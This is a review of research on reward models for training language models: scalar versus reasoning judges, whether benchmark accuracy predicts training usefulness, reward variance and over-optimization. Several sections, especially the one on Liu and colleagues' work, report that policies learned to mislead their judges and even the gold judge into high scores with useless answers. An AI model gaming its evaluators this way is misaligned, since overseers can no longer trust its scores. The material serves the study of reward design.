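The extra accuracy on stories is small, however. On LitBench, the Gemma judge scored 0.3 points higher than a version trained with DPO, a difference of about six pairs. It also scored eight points below Fein and colleagues' best models, which were trained only on stories. Li, Wang and colleagues used a broad mixture of training data and don't report a scalar model trained on it, so the results can't show whether a scalar or a generative model would have learned more from the same votes.

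### Image quality

Reward models for image generators face a similar problem, because people choose between pictures partly by how they look. In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to write a critique of the images before scoring them. It assesses how well the image follows the request, how faithful an edit is to the original, visual and physical quality, and any text in the picture.

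Its training data began as 80,000 pairs with only a preference label. Given each label, a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, wrote reasons for it. The researchers then gave the larger model its own reasons without the label and kept only those from which it could recover the preference, about 72% of them. They trained the smaller judge to write these reasons without the label.

| Judge | Multimodal RewardBench 2, new images | Multimodal RewardBench 2, edits | GenAI-Bench, new images | GenAI-Bench, edits |
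|---|---|---|---|---|
| RationalRewards, from Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.2% | 70.3% | 69.8% | 80.1% |
| RationalRewards, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.3% | 68.5% | 66.4% | 75.7% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 59.8% | – | 67.9% | – |
| EditReward-7B | – | 67.2% | – | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after plain distillation | 57.4% | 65.6% | 59.3% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, untrained | 64.1% | 67.3% | 66.9% | 76.3% |

The main version of RationalRewards beats UnifiedReward and EditReward, the two models that the paper treats as scalar baselines, but the comparison also reflects differences in training data and base model. With the older Qwen2.5 base, RationalRewards leads by 1.3 to 10 points on three of the four tests and trails UnifiedReward by 1.5 points on the other, so the paper's claim that this version still exceeds earlier scalar models isn't true of that test.

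Plain distillation is a cleaner comparison because it used the same base model, teacher and amount of data, but the teacher wrote its judgments without access to people's choices. The resulting judge did worse than its teacher on every test, by up to 13.5 points, while the judge whose teacher was given the choices matched or beat the teacher on every test. This agrees with the evidence from stories that a judge of taste needs human choices in its training, whether or not it reasons.

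Mahan and colleagues' judge generalized badly after training on explanations written by a writer who already knew the answer. The approach worked better for Wang, Wei and colleagues, possibly because they removed explanations that didn't support the preference, but they don't report results without that filter.

Judging images is only partly a matter of taste. A judge can check whether a requested red bicycle is in the picture or whether a sign is spelled correctly, and several of the four criteria involve such checks. The paper doesn't report preference accuracy separately for each criterion, so the gain may come mainly from finding visible mistakes.

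The researchers also used their judge, RationalRewards, as a reward for training image generators. It raised the score of FLUX.1-dev, an open image model, from 61.0 to 70.3 on UniGenBench++, a test of how well images follow prompts. Using the untrained 32-billion-parameter judge as the reward raised the score to 66.5, while a scalar reward called MultiReward lowered it to 60.1. RationalRewards had its largest lead over MultiReward, 16.4 points, in rendering text, where mistakes are easy to verify. It led by 11.2 points in style, mostly because MultiReward lowered that score from 85.0 to 76.1, while RationalRewards raised it to 87.2.

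## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness

RationalRewards did well both on image benchmarks and as a reward for training image generators. Developers who choose a reward model by its benchmark score assume that the score predicts how well the model will work in training. They rely on benchmarks because a full training run with every candidate would cost far more.

Four papers have tested, for language models, whether benchmark accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from theory. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) treats one reward model as the truth and measures how well others can replace it. The papers introducing PPE (Frick and colleagues) and RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues) compare benchmark scores with the results of using the reward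 models.

| Study | Reward models | Generative ones | Use | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues | 7 in the main test, 4 public ones in another | None | Reinforcement learning | A reward model treated as the truth |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, forming 90 pairs | None | Best-of-N and reinforcement learning | A reward model treated as the truth |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | None | DPO | 12,190 human votes |
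| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Number not stated | Best-of-16 | Seven test sets |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | None | Reinforcement learning | Nine test sets |

None of the four groups trained a policy on a generative reward model, so their training results apply to reasoning judges only if those judges make similar kinds of mistakes to the reward models the groups used.

### How an accurate reward model can teach slowly

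Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between scores. It raises an answer's probability if the answer's score is above the policy's average and lowers it if the score is below. If all the likely answers get nearly the same score, every adjustment is tiny.

Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's mean score on the same prompt. Let V be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. They prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

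V^(−1/3)

If V is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to both true quality and the reward model's own score, no matter how accurate it is.

Suppose a policy gives four answers to a prompt, each with a probability of 25%. Two invented reward models score them:

| | True quality | Narrow model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
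| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| Answer C | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Answer D | 0.0 | 0.47 | 0.4 |
| Pairs in the right order | – | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Reward variance | – | 0.0005 | 0.065 |

If the policy stores a separate weight for each answer, one training step multiplies each answer's probability by

e^(s × p × (score − mean score))

and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. Here p is the answer's current probability and s is the step size. With s = 4, the narrow model raises the probability of A from 25% to 25.8%, while the wide model raises it to 36.1%. The policy's average quality starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.508 with the narrow model and 0.565 with the wide one, although the wide model gets a third of the pairs wrong.

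The wide model works here because it scores the best answer highest. If it had given its 0.9 to D, it would have moved the policy quickly in the wrong direction. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can rank almost every pair wrongly and still improve a policy faster than a perfectly accurate model does, by scoring one excellent answer far above the rest. They also prove that the best reward model can depend on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores only to answers that a particular policy never gives. Both proofs assume the same simplified kind of policy as the example, and exact calculations instead of estimates from sampled answers.

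Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. The narrow model would pick A from the four answers every time. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

### Whether GRPO removes the problem

GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation, so their scale doesn't matter. In the example, the narrow model's scores become +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the wide model's become +1.57, −1.18, 0 and −0.39. With a step size of 1, training with the narrow model, which is more accurate, now raises the policy's average quality to 0.588, compared with 0.563 for the wide model.

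In one experiment, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a scalar reward model, as the true reward. To create a perfectly accurate model with low variance, they multiplied ArmoRM's rewards by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. The ranking of answers stayed the same, but those prompts now had almost no influence on training, and the policy improved much more slowly than with less accurate models. They trained with RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt but doesn't divide by the spread. GRPO would largely undo the change, because it rescales the rewards for each prompt separately. The researchers tried GRPO only when they repeated their test with public reward models.

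They also tried dividing each model's rewards by their typical spread within a prompt at the start of training, and the link between variance and learning speed remained. But they used the same divisor for all prompts, which can't restore the spread on the half of the prompts where they had flattened the rewards.

Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a prompt if the judge gives every sampled answer the same score, such as 7 out of 10. If the scores differ only by chance, dividing by their standard deviation makes those differences as influential as real ones. Ties and noise are therefore bigger problems for GRPO than small score differences. Judges that give whole-number scores, or whose scores fall in a narrower range after reasoning, could be especially prone to these problems.

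### Variance and accuracy in practice

The other reward models in the experiment came from ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Razin and colleagues varied how many of the training pairs came from the policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and took the rest from UltraFeedback. They scaled each reward model's scores to a total variance of 1, so a reward variance of 0.63 means that 63% of the variance was between answers to the same prompt.

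| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality. Accuracy correlated negatively with that gain, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on UltraFeedback answers. The two perfectly accurate rewards have the lowest variance, which helps explain the negative correlations. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers decrease together, so comparing these models can't show which of the two matters.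 The last two rows provide the evidence that variance is a separate factor.

Variance affected speed more than the final result. Some trained reward models improved the policy faster than the true reward did in the first couple of passes. With longer training, however, their benefit levelled off sooner, and true quality could fall.

The table also shows a risk in relying on ordinary benchmarks, whose answers come from models other than the policy. The reward model with no training pairs from the policy was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback answers but the least accurate on the answers it would score during policy training. Such reward models were poor at training the policy and tended to cause over-optimization.

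High variance alone isn't enough either. In the test with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained on it gained the most in the reward it assigned, but not in true quality. The best reward model differed between policies, and the most accurate one wasn't always the best.

### Replacing the truth with an imperfect copy

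Wen and colleagues trained ten scalar reward models from Llama-3-8B on preference data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. They treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect substitutes. For every pair, they measured how often the substitute agreed with the truth on RewardBench's answers, and how much of the possible improvement a policy gained from it:

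recovered share = (quality with the substitute − starting quality) / (quality with the truth − starting quality)

If the true reward raises a policy's quality from 1.0 to 3.0 and the substitute raises it to 2.5, the recovered share is 75%.

Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the recovered share for best-of-N and 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Wen and colleagues call the link weak. That seems too harsh for best-of-N, though substitutes with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies. The design may also make accuracy look more useful than it is, because the ten models differed mainly in how noisy their labels were, while published reward models also differ in base model, training data and bias toward certain styles.

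How accuracy was measured affected how well it predicted the result. With best-of-N, accuracy on a category of prompts correlated fairly well with results in that category (0.61 for maths and 0.72 for code). With PPO, the correlation was 0.53 for code but only 0.15 for maths. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during PPO training. This test would be worth repeating with reasoning judges, because their clearest advantage is in maths.

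The quality of the test answers also mattered. The most informative pairs for best-of-N compared a middling answer with a poor one, while those for PPO compared a very good answer with a middling one. A policy trained with PPO moves further from its starting point and gives more high-ranking answers, so the reward model's mistakes about those answers do more damage.

Testing on the policy's own answers instead of RewardBench's original ones lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N but raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. This seems to conflict with the Pythia experiment, where accuracy on the policy's answers and accuracy on other answers diverged. The difference probably comes from how the researchers created their reward models. Flipping labels makes a model worse on all kinds of answers, while changing the source of the training pairs can make it better on one kind and worse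 on another.

### Why accuracy can miss over-optimization

Wen and colleagues also work out how accuracy should relate to over-optimization in the simplest case. They assume that a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. Choosing answers with high scores then partly means choosing answers with lucky noise. On average, each extra point of score brings only d points of true quality, where

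d = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

The paper links d to accuracy by numerical calculation, but a standard result for correlated normal variables gives an exact formula:

d = sin²(π × (accuracy − 1/2))

At 70% accuracy, about 35% of an apparent gain is real. The share rises to 65% at 80% accuracy and 90% at 90% accuracy. In this simple case, a developer would need to know only the model's accuracy.

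The experiments didn't always follow this curve. Stronger selection hardly ever reduced true quality when the model trained on unflipped labels defined it. When a model trained with 15% of labels flipped defined it instead, true quality eventually fell with nearly every substitute. Independent noise can't cause this decline, because d is never negative. The substitutes must have made systematic mistakes, concentrated among their highest-scoring answers. Accuracy measures how often a reward model judges pairs correctly, but not whether its mistakes involve the answers that optimization favors.

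### Human votes on trained policies

Frick and colleagues used human judgments to test whether benchmark accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine scalar reward models scored the answers. For each reward model, they paired its top answer to a prompt with a lower-ranked one and used the pairs to train a copy of Llama with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the nine trained copies with one another and with three unmodified Llama models.

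The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216 on the Arena's rating scale, and the worst scored 1172, a gap at which users would prefer the best over the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original Llama's 1178, though the differences were within the margin of error.

The researchers then compared these ratings with 12 metrics over 12 domains. Accuracy on individual human preference pairs was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. Metrics based on how well a reward model ranked 20 language models overall had almost no correlation with the ratings. A reward model can rank the language models correctly by favoring the generally stronger ones, even if it often misjudges the individual answers that training depends on.

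Accuracy on questions with checkable answers predicted the votes less well than human preference accuracy did, and maths was the most informative of these domains. Averaged over the five domains, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.60. For example, InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model was more accurate on these questions than the 7-billion-parameter version (63% and 60%), but its policy scored lower (1173 and 1204). When the researchers adjusted the votes for style, the link with human preference accuracy became slightly weaker, but the link with correctness stayed the same.

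RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. The researchers had chosen reward models that already did well on RewardBench, so this result shows only that the benchmark couldn't rank the leading models of 2024. It might still have separated good models from bad ones.

With only nine policies, the 0.77 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.95. It is also the best result from more than 70 combinations of metric and domain, so it is probably partly luck. The preference pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena, and this shared source would favor human preference accuracy as a predictor.

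Language models used as judges did well on the metric that best predicted a reward model's usefulness. GPT-4o agreed with 67.7% of the human preferences, and the reward model Athene-RM-70B agreed with 66.6%. But Frick and colleagues didn't train a policy on any judge's verdicts, so their results don't show whether GPT-4o's small lead would produce a better policy.

### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

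Malik and colleagues ran the largest test of whether benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N performance. The 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, before preference training, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets, which included maths, code, factual questions and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. Factuality scores were the most informative, and maths scores predicted results on maths and code well. The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak policy, because stronger ones gave too many correct answers to reveal differences between reward models. The correlation may be lower for policies that seldom make mistakes.

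They also used 17 scalar reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. The model averaged 54.1 on nine test sets before PPO, and the version that Tulu's developers had trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Result with best-of-16 | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, with Tulu preference data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately or unusually weak | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
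| Tulu base, only Skywork preference data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Over all 17 runs, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is about 0.72, but only because of the three weak models; without them, it is about −0.72. For the same reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results is 0.92 with the weak models and 0.66 without them.

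For the well-matched reward models in the first row, a higher benchmark score made no visible difference to PPO. Their scores ranged over almost 19 points, but the resulting policies ranged over only 1.2. The negative correlation is explained by the three reward models in the last row, which were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct. They had the highest benchmark scores and made the best choices in best-of-16, but improved the policy by at most 2.3 points in PPO. Changing the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point didn't close the gap.

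Malik and colleagues report the same pattern for RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE, so a different benchmark wouldn't have helped. Even human preference accuracy, the best predictor in the Chatbot Arena experiment, correlates at about −0.3 with the PPO results across the 14 stronger reward models.

They conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same model family as the policy. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own policy, instead of using the published model. The evidence for a general rule is limited, because it comes from one policy and three mismatched reward models that share a base. The Arena experiment also doesn't fit the rule. InternLM2's smaller reward model belongs to a different family from the Llama policy but produced one of the better results, while a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1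 did no better than leaving the policy unchanged.

The training methods may explain this difference. In the Arena experiment, the reward models scored only answers that the original Llama had written, and DPO then trained on a fixed set of pairs. This is closer to best-of-16 than to PPO, in which the reward model scores new answers as the policy changes. Best-of-N also limits how far the policy can move from the original. KL divergence, the usual measure of that distance, is about log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.8 for 16 answers. PPO has no built-in limit, so the policy can drift toward answers that the reward model scores incorrectly.

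### Better predictors

Razin and colleagues found the strongest correlation in these studies by averaging reward variance with accuracy on both the policy's answers and UltraFeedback answers. This average had a correlation of 0.94 with the early gain in true quality. The result comes from seven rewards, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so it needs testing on reward models that weren't built to demonstrate the effect.

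Other improvements were smaller. When Wen and colleagues used five answers per prompt instead of two, the correlation for their best metric rose from 0.64 to 0.68 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.69 for PPO, which is within or close to the margin of error. Frick and colleagues raised their best correlation to 0.80 by scoring each reward model on its weakest categories instead of its average. This may help because a policy in training can exploit any kind of prompt on which its reward model is weak, but with nine policies the increase could easily be chance.

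RewardBench 2's Ties category partly measures the distances between reward scores as well as their order. It checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among equally right ones. Results in this category correlated only weakly with best-of-16 results, which is unsurprising because best-of-16 picks the highest-scoring answer regardless of its margin.

A developer can measure reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers without training anything. Razin and colleagues used 500 prompts with 10 answers each. Variance is straightforward to measure for a scalar model, but for a pairwise judge the developer must first convert verdicts into scores, and the result would depend on whether they use a tournament, Elo ratings or a count of wins. With a pointwise reasoning judge, part of the spread in scores comes from differences between runs rather than between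 answers. Scoring each answer several times would separate the two.

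## What happens when policies are trained on each kind of judge

The training runs in the previous section used only scalar reward models. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead ran reinforcement learning with direct and reasoning judges, mostly on open-ended requests with no answer key. Their study has no scalar model, so it isolates the effect of reasoning better than the effect of output format. Three smaller studies compare scalar with generative rewards.

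### A language model as the gold judge

To detect over-optimization, researchers need to measure true quality throughout training, and human ratings would be expensive at that scale. Liu and colleagues used a gold judge, a stronger judge whose verdicts they treated as the truth. This was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, run at its highest reasoning effort. It labelled the data for training smaller judges and later graded the policies trained on those judges. Because the model is open, the researchers could copy its reasoning as well as its scores.

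The gold judge scored each answer from 0 to 9. The answers came from a pool of existing language models, and about 164,000 scored examples remained after filtering. The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Direct judges learned to output the gold judge's score immediately. Reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning and score. They then trained with GRPO on the reward

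1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

where 81 is the largest possible squared error. If the gold score is 7, a prediction of 5 earns 0.95 and a prediction of 0 earns 0.40. An invalid output earns −1. This second stage mostly taught the judges to finish in the right format. After imitation alone, 5–10% of their outputs were malformed, and reinforcement learning reduced that to under 1%.

Liu and colleagues then trained three policies on these judges: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For each prompt, the policy generated eight answers and the judge scored each one separately. The reward was the probability-weighted mean of the ten possible scores. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, the gold judge graded the policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

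### Similar agreement, opposite results

Most policies trained on direct judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge they were trained on, while their scores from the gold judge fell. This over-optimization occurred with all three policies and all four sizes of direct judge. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores generally peaked higher and fell later. The researchers also trained the Llama policy on the 14-billion-parameter judge with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. They tried four penalty strengths, but the gold judge's scores still fell.

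Policies trained on reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters also received near-maximum scores from their own judges, but their scores from the gold judge kept rising. Those gold scores improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policies' gold scores eventually fell, though they peaked higher and then dropped less than those of policies trained on the direct judge of the same size.

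The judges' agreement with the gold judge on existing answers did not predict these results. Liu and colleagues measured this agreement on 738 test examples with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Here, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
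|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14B | 87.82 | Fell after a peak |
| Direct, 14B, with rubrics | 89.72 | Fell after a peak |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.34 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | Over-optimized, as with direct judges |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Over-optimized, as with direct judges |
| Reasoning, 8B, medium length | 85.99 | Better than with short reasoning, worse than with long |
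| Reasoning, 8B, short | 79.88 | Over-optimized more than with medium length |

The 14-billion-parameter direct judge agreed with the gold judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but the gold judge rated the policies trained on it lower. With rubrics, the direct judge had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained on it still got worse.

The difference probably doesn't show up on the test examples because they came from the same collection as the training examples. A policy that has trained for hundreds of steps writes answers unlike any in that collection, and a judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can be badly wrong about these. Wen and colleagues' experiments pointed to the same weakness in benchmark accuracy.

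### Copied reasoning, rubrics and length

Liu and colleagues varied the training to find out why the reasoning judges did better. In one variant, they left out the imitation stage and trained the judges only with GRPO on the gold scores. These judges still reasoned before scoring, but policies trained on them over-optimized as badly as those trained on direct judges. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, leaving out imitation lowered agreement by less than one point but was enough to make the policy over-optimize.

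An untrained Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode was also of little use as a judge. The scores it gave the policies rose quickly, but the gold judge's scores showed only limited improvement.

The rubrics tested whether a direct judge could do as well if given some of the gold judge's knowledge. For each prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote a list of criteria without seeing any answers, and the direct judge received the list both during its own training and while scoring the policy. The rubrics raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90 and a trained one's from 87.82 to 89.72. They did not stop over-optimization, so general criteria for a prompt were no substitute for learning how the gold judge applied its criteria to particular answers.

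To test the effect of length, the researchers had the gold judge reason at lower effort and trained 8-billion-parameter judges on the shorter reasoning. These judges wrote 43, 200 and 982 tokens on average. Longer reasoning led to higher agreement and to policies that the gold judge scored higher. The short-reasoning judge also had fewer training examples, about 125,000 versus 164,000 for the long-reasoning judge, because the researchers kept only examples on which low and high effort led to the same score. This may partly explain its weaker results.

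These variations change the meaning of the main comparison. For every training example, a direct judge saw only the gold judge's one-digit score, while a reasoning judge also saw the gold judge's explanation, often hundreds of words long. The reasoning judges therefore learned far more about the model that would later grade their policies. A fairer test of reasoning itself would train a judge on the gold judge's scores and another model's reasoning, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

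### High scores without good answers

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained on the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the high-scoring outputs misled the judges and were not good answers.

"Better" in this experiment therefore means only that gpt-oss-120b gave higher scores, not that users would prefer the answers. This gold judge gave low scores to the failed policies trained on direct judges, but high scores to this policy, which had also failed. A developer who monitored training with the gold judge would have stopped the direct-judge runs and kept this policy, even though its answers were useless.

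One likely explanation is that the reasoning judges learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. A policy that learned to mislead a reasoning judge would then often mislead the gold judge too. This fits the results for judges trained without imitating the gold judge, whose policies got high scores only from the judges that had trained them.

But the same policy also did well with a grader that had no part in its training, so shared weaknesses with one gold judge can't be the whole explanation. On Arena-Hard-V2, where OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared each answer with a baseline model's, the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored 89.6% in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include software engineering and maths. The policies built on the two Qwen models did not reach the same level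 on this benchmark.

Instructions to the judges offered little protection. The original prompt already included an instruction to give very low scores to answers written to manipulate the score, and several revisions of the gold judge's prompt did not solve the problem.

The paper's example from this policy comes from step 1,100, after the gold judge's scores rose rapidly. The slower improvement before that may have been real. Human ratings of answers from earlier in training could settle this, and would show whether a developer can benefit from a reasoning judge by stopping training early enough. For now, the experiment shows that reasoning judges trained this way imitate their gold judge more faithfully when a policy is trained against them, which is useful only to the extent that the gold judge is right.

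### Turning verdicts into rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, but many generative reward models only pick the better of two. Liu and colleagues' main experiments avoided this problem because their judges scored one answer at a time. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RRC* that the usual way of converting these choices into scores wastes much of a generative model's advantage.

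In one study, researchers trained a scalar and a generative reward model from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the human preferences in HelpSteer3. Only the generative model also learned from the annotators' written reasons, and it was clearly better at ranking pairs of answers from RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The researchers then used each reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval2, a set of general requests for which a language model decides whether the policy's answer or a reference model's is better. The two policies scored almost the same, 30.5% with the scalar model and 31.4% with the generative one.

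The usual way to convert a judge's comparisons into rewards is to use the policy's most likely answer as a reference. The reward for any other answer is the probability the judge gives to the verdict that it beats the reference. A judge is often nearly certain after writing out its reasoning, so almost every reward is close to 0 or 1.

Suppose a policy writes four answers, and the judge would rank them A, B, C, D from best to worst. The reference happens to fall between C and D. The table shows the rewards from the usual method and from counting how many of the other three answers each one beats, before and after GRPO standardizes them:

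| Answer | Probability of beating the reference | After standardization | Wins | After standardization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | +0.58 | 3 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.99 | +0.58 | 2 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.99 | +0.58 | 1 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.01 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

When the rewards are probabilities, the policy learns to avoid D but not to prefer A to C. When they are win counts, it learns to write more answers like A and fewer like C. Win counts also guarantee some variance in the rewards, which affects how fast a policy learns.

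Win counts can fail when verdicts form a cycle. Suppose the judge gives eight verdicts on each pair and prefers A to B by 7 to 1, B to C by 6 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 3. If all three beat D, they tie with two wins each. Wang, Zhu and colleagues resolve such cycles by prioritizing the verdicts with the most support. Here the vote for C over A is the closest, so they discard it, and the order is again A, B, C, D.

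A second version compares each of the policy's answers with "anchors", a set of answers written by a fixed reference policy, instead of with the policy's other answers. The reward is the number of anchors an answer beats. Because the anchors don't change during training, a policy beats more of them as it improves, whereas its average number of wins against its own answers always stays the same.

The table gives AlpacaEval2 results for policies that reason before they answer. The starting policy scored 27.4%.

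| Source of the reward | 3B reward model | 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 30.5% | 33.2% |
| Verdict probability, with reasoning | 31.4% | 35.8% |
| Verdict probability, without reasoning | 32.4% | 35.1% |
| Wins among the policy's answers | 36.4% | 38.7% |
| The same, with eight votes per pair | 37.8% | 40.0% |
| Wins over anchors | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| The same, with eight votes per pair | 37.5% | 41.3% |

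The paper's main result is the rise from 35.8% to 41.3% with the larger reward model. Replacing probabilities with wins over anchors added 3.6 points, and voting added the other 1.9. Policies that answer without reasoning first gained less, rising from 32.5% with the better probability method to 35.2% with anchors, and voting didn't improve on that.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to having generative models rank answers, which they consider a better use of these models than scoring. But a scalar model can also rank four answers, and a developer could turn that ranking into rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The main results don't include this control, so the gain may come from rank-based rewards in general. They also don't include win counts from a direct judge, although the results with verdict probabilities suggest that reasoning made little difference in that setting.

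The researchers also say that win counts reflect how much better one answer is than another, but this isn't true of wins among the policy's own answers. If the verdicts are consistent, four answers always get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, however much they differ in quality. Anchors can preserve some of this information, because more of them are likely to fall between two answers of very different quality.

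Since AlpacaEval2 uses a language model as grader, the policies might have improved their scores by misleading it, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The maths results make this less likely, because MATH-500 has an answer key. There, the policy trained with the larger reward model scored 41.2% with verdict probabilities and 48.6% with anchors and voting. On Arena-Hard-V2, the policy scored 11.2%, far below the suspiciously high scores of Liu and colleagues' policies.

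Win counts don't prevent over-optimization, because a better conversion of verdicts into rewards passes on all the judge's preferences more precisely, including the mistaken ones. Liu and colleagues also trained Llama policies on pairwise judges with 8 billion parameters, rewarding each answer by the share of other answers it beat. The direct judge chose the same answer as the gold judge on 90.0% of test pairs, and the reasoning judge did so on 94.8%. When the gold judge compared the policies' answers with GPT-4o's, the policy trained on the direct judge again showed over-optimization, while the one trained on the reasoning judge improved strongly. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the second policy scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about level with o3 on both, but it too had learned to mislead its graders.

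### Smaller differences in other studies

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a pairwise judge that first lists the differences between two answers and labels each one material or immaterial. The judge turns the material differences into criteria, compares the answers on each criterion and then decides. The paper uses this judge and several other sources of preferences to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. The table shows the resulting policies' win rates, including a length-adjusted AlpacaEval score. Both benchmarks use language models as graders.

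| Source of preferences | Kind | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 51.3% | 33.5% | 36.2% | 40.3% |
| ArmoRM | Scalar | 50.8% | 37.6% | 38.1% | 42.2% |
| Skywork-RM | Scalar | 55.1% | 44.8% | 41.5% | 47.1% |
| RubricRM | Generative | 52.9% | 47.0% | 41.3% | 47.1% |
| RightDiff 4B | Generative | 53.8% | 45.8% | 41.6% | 47.1% |
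| RightDiff 8B | Generative | 56.4% | 47.1% | 42.5% | 48.7% |

The best generative model leads the best scalar model by 1.6 points, while the two scalar models differ by 4.9 points. The choice of a particular reward model therefore mattered more than whether it was scalar or generative. The models also differ in training data and base model, so the 1.6-point lead can't be attributed to reasoning.

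Benchmark accuracy was again a poor predictor of policy performance. In Chen and colleagues' results, ArmoRM averages 79.1% on RewardBench and RM-Bench and the 8-billion-parameter RubricRM averages 76.3%, yet the policy trained with RubricRM scored almost five points higher than the one trained with ArmoRM.

The figures don't support the paper's further claim that RightDiff avoids rewarding length, while policies trained with other reward models score noticeably lower after adjusting for length. The adjustment lowers the score of the policy trained with RightDiff 8B by 4.6 points, but lowers the score of the policy trained with Skywork-RM by only 3.3. It slightly raises the score of the policy trained with ArmoRM.

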